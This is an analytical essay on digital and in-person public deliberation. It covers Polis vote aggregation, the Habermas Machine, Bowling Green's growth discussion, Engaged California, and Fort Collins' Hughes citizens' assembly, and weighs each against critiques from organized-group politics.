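In 2023, Gilman and Levin described how Taiwan and Louisville had used the platform Polis. A participant writes a short statement, and the others agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to it, but they can add their own statements. The software builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, places people with similar voting records near each other on a map, and divides them into groups. It does not need anyone's age, party or address. It then calculates what share of each group agrees with each statement.

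Suppose 100 people vote on a city's bus plans, and the software finds one group of 60 and another of 40. Statement A would turn the parking lane on Main Street into a bus lane. Statement B would run buses until midnight on weekends.

| Statement | Support in group of 60 | Support in group of 40 | Support overall | Group shares multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bus lane | 95% (57 people) | 15% (6 people) | 63% | 0.14 |
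| B: later buses | 60% (36 people) | 60% (24 people) | 60% | 0.36 |

A wins by three votes on a raw count. Polis measures agreement across groups by multiplying the shares, so weak support in either group lowers the score, and B scores well above A.

A council that wants to pass something without a fight would find this useful. But multiplying the shares gives the smaller group as much weight as the larger one, so a minority can block a proposal that most people want. If the 40 are mostly drivers protecting free parking, the council may have good reason to side with the 60. The method also favors statements that are easy to like, such as "Buses should be on time", which would probably beat both.

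Neither score shows that anyone weighed the question. In the smaller group, 34 people did not support the bus lane, and the map doesn't show why. In public deliberation they would have to explain why, perhaps because the shops on Main Street take deliveries from that lane. A supporter could then suggest letting vans use it before 10 a.m. Someone on Polis might think of that too, but nobody there has to hear the objection first. A workable answer to Gilman and Jacob's question about the line is that deliberation starts when people have to deal with each other's reasons and might change their minds.

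City staff are unlikely to read thousands of statements closely. After voting ends, a language model can sort the statements by topic and describe where the groups agree. Its summary can easily omit views that only a few people hold. The city can reduce this risk by publishing the statements and vote counts with the summary, so that residents can check it.

Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested a larger role for the model in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support, the members ranked and criticized them, and the model revised. In experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those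 of human mediators more often than not, and group members' views tended to move closer together.

This is good evidence that a model can draft a compromise, since the researchers compared it with people doing the same job. It is weaker evidence about deliberation, because the members wrote to the model rather than to each other, and no government was set to act on what they agreed.

### Bowling Green and California

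In early 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, whose population was projected to double by 2050, used Polis for a month-long discussion of how to handle growth. Carolyn Lukensmeyer, who has spent decades organizing public deliberation, reports in *Democracy in Practice* (2026) that nearly 8,000 residents, roughly a tenth of the community, took part and cast over a million votes. She gives much of the credit for the turnout to conversations that clergy, teachers, business owners and other local leaders held in living rooms around the county before the platform opened.

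The 8,000 participants cast a million votes, or about 125 each. Few people are likely to weigh 125 proposals about a city's future carefully, so the result is best read as a large, detailed record of opinion.

Jigsaw, a research unit at Google, used AI to sort the material into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. One theme it found was that residents wanted Bowling Green to build its own identity and not try to be Nashville. Lukensmeyer says a generic sentiment-analysis tool would have missed this. She is probably right, and the AI clearly saved reading time. But a local person reading the comments would have noticed the theme too, and she does not compare the AI with human readers.

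Lukensmeyer says local leaders gained a mandate and a vision for 2050. She does not name any decision they made differently as a result, and she asks how the community will hold them to it.

Engaged California, the state's online public input program, began after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. In *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?*, Marino and Weinberg (2026) write that more than 900 people affected by the fires posted over 1,300 comments, weighed 19 policy options and produced an action plan. They say the plan is now shaping decisions on moving utility lines underground, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits. Jeffery Marino directs the state office that runs the program, and Micah Weinberg helped design it, so the claim needs independent checking. Lukensmeyer puts participation in the first phase at tens of thousands. The two figures may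 count different things, but the lower one is the safer guide to how many people joined the discussion.

The site offered information in several languages, including Spanish, Korean and Armenian, but according to Lukensmeyer it did not translate residents' posts. A Korean speaker and a Spanish speaker could both take part without being able to read each other's posts. Machine translation, an ordinary use of AI, would have helped deliberation here more than a better summary.

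In May 2026 California opened a survey on AI's economic effects to all residents and planned video discussions among a random, representative group for June. Two years earlier, Gilman and Jacob had urged cities to seek this kind of public input into AI governance, which gives affected people a say in whether, where and under what rules AI is used. Marino and Weinberg expected participants to face hard choices, such as whether to tax the AI industry or protect California's lead in it.

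The results Governor Gavin Newsom announced in October were more general. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), residents most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. None of these priorities settles the question about taxes. The state had promised in the California Office of Data and Innovation's *Engaging Californians* to highlight disagreement as well as consensus, and a legislator deciding on a tax would need to know about the disagreement.

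The recommendations are supposed to "help guide policy decisions." The announcement lists them alongside the governor's AI laws, but at least one of those laws, a 2025 transparency law for the most advanced AI systems, came before the survey. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and Lukensmeyer wonders whether the program will survive a change of administration. "Civic Power" is about this dependence on who holds office.

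### Assemblies without AI

Most of what Gilman published in 2025 concerned participation that does not need AI. With Jacob she wrote a brief on the Possibility Lab, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that helps public agencies work with residents. Lerman, who directs the lab, describes its method in six steps, none of which requires AI. An agency first decides why it wants residents' help, then finds community partners and chooses a way of working with them. The agency and its partners then carry out the work, compile what they learn, and test both the process and the resulting reforms.

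The method is useful for Gilman's question about deliberation because it starts with the purpose. In Lerman's example, an agency wants to fix unequal internet access. If it does not know why some households lack a connection, it should explore the problem widely. If it already has a list of solutions, it should ask the affected communities to help choose among them. An online platform works well for collecting many experiences and ideas. Choosing between costly options requires people to weigh trade-offs more slowly, which Lerman associates with assemblies.

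The Possibility Lab's *Policymaking for Impact* (2025), a sponsored article on the news site CalMatters, describes work with state agencies whose recommendations "will inform" policy on climate, land use and energy. This wording gives residents little assurance that the recommendations will change policy. New America also thanks the lab for its "collaboration and support," so Gilman and Jacob were writing about a partner.

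Residents had much more influence in Fort Collins, Colorado, where the city owned the 165-acre site of the demolished Hughes Stadium. In 2021 voters had required the city to keep it as public open land, but they had not decided whether to use it for wildlife habitat, bike trails or something else. The city eventually turned to a citizens' assembly of 20 residents, chosen by lot to reflect the population. The Hughes Civic Assembly's *Final Report* (2025) records 30 hours of in-person discussion between April 12 and May 4, 2025.

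A committee of twelve other residents decided what background material the assembly should see. Assembly members heard from city staff, environmental scientists and advocates in public sessions, then worked in small private groups so that they could change their minds without an audience. The city paid them a small stipend and covered meals and childcare. The assembly recommended a natural area of about 60 acres, along with trails, places for outdoor learning and gatherings, and continuing consultation with Indigenous leaders. Lukensmeyer says none of the organized interest groups had proposed this combination.

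The City Council adopted a modified version in September. A group called Friends of Hughes Natural Area had collected enough signatures for a vote on turning the whole site into a natural area, and the council put both plans on the November ballot. The mixed plan received 67% support and the natural area 45%.

In New America's *The People's Plan for Hughes* (2025), Gilman and Jacob write that voters were "endorsing the process that produced it." The vote isn't enough to establish that, because some voters may have trusted the assembly while others may have just wanted bike trails. People could also support both measures, and at least 12% did if the same people voted on each. Still, a plan drawn up by twenty residents survived a council vote and a citywide ballot, which is more than most public consultation achieves. Planning began in April 2026, and the city expects a framework plan in 2027,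 according to the City of Fort Collins' *Foothills Multi-Use Site*.

In a simple random draw of twenty people, a group that makes up 5% of the population has a 36% chance of getting no seat. Organizers can correct for this by balancing the draw, but only on the traits they choose.

Gilman's next project takes assemblies to community colleges. In a 2025 brief, she, Jacob and Logan Hage recommend these colleges for their "hyperlocal focus and their ties to regional economies." New America is working on pilots with Campus Compact, a coalition of colleges that promotes civic engagement. Students and faculty would work on specific local problems, and AI has no stated role. Campus Compact says assemblies could help colleges with "creating buy-in," among other things. That phrase is worrying because a college that has already decided which programs to cut may want support for its decision more than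 advice.

Gilman has also worked on a funders' guide to citizens' assemblies and on a new pooled fund. As with participatory budgeting, she both promotes these assemblies and writes about them.

### Organized groups and disinterested citizens

In *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that assemblies and deliberation get too much attention. They say that researchers on AI and democracy imagine citizens who reason together and set aside their interests. In practice, they argue, people come to politics as members of groups that compete for power, and the losers accept defeat because they expect another chance. Random selection produces a body with no lasting ties among its members. They accept that such bodies can supplement ordinary politics, and admit that their contrast is sharper than the real differences.

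Farrell and Han's main example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition of churches, Islamic centers, childcare providers and rural organizers. When the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, many of ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, while much of its Muslim coalition supported the decision. Its organizers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday to work through conflicts of interest. The coalition held together, and the next year it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority. This account comes from ISAIAH's former director, and Farrell and Han acknowledge that few groups work so well.

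They also cite David Robinson's history of the US algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donor families who had different ideas of fairness. It took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. The case is a real-world parallel to letting applicants help set the rules for housing software, and it suggests that people with much at stake can handle a technical question.

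The objection applies to some of what Gilman wrote in 2025, but not to her work as a whole. "Civic Power" made a similar case in 2019, and the Dallas group she praised for uniting congregations against payday lenders organized in much the same way as ISAIAH. But in Gilman and Jacob's account of Fort Collins, the lasting organization, Friends of Hughes Natural Area, appears mainly as a threat to the assembly's plan, even though by the standards of "Civic Power" residents who organize, collect signatures and force a vote are doing what they should.

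The assembly has finished its work, and nothing in its design keeps its twenty members organized. If the 60 acres of natural area shrink during two years of planning, the group that lost the vote will probably be the one to notice. Gilman's older work therefore contains a good answer to Farrell and Han, but she would have to apply it to assemblies by asking who will follow through on their recommendations after the members disband.

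Farrell and Han do suggest that an AI tool like the Habermas Machine might help an organized group find common purpose among members with different interests. That would fit Gilman's idea of civic power well, since the group would still exist afterwards to act on that purpose.

### Measuring the results

Lerman wants every project to record how organizers chose the topic and recruited participants, how many people dropped out, and what policies changed. Lukensmeyer provides some of this information for her three cases, but she gives no before-and-after measure of trust for any of them, even though restoring trust is her main argument for such projects. It is also one of Gilman and Jacob's three claims for digital tools. Lerman warns that people who give up their time and then see no change may end up more cynical than before.

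Assemblies offer a fairly cheap way to test whether taking part changes people's trust in the city. A lottery divides volunteers into those who get a seat and a similar group who don't. Surveying both groups before the assembly, just afterwards and two years later would separate the effect of taking part from the kind of person who signs up. Twenty members are too few for a reliable answer, so several cities would have to ask the same questions and pool the results. The last survey matters most, because by then people would know what the city had done with the assembly's advice.
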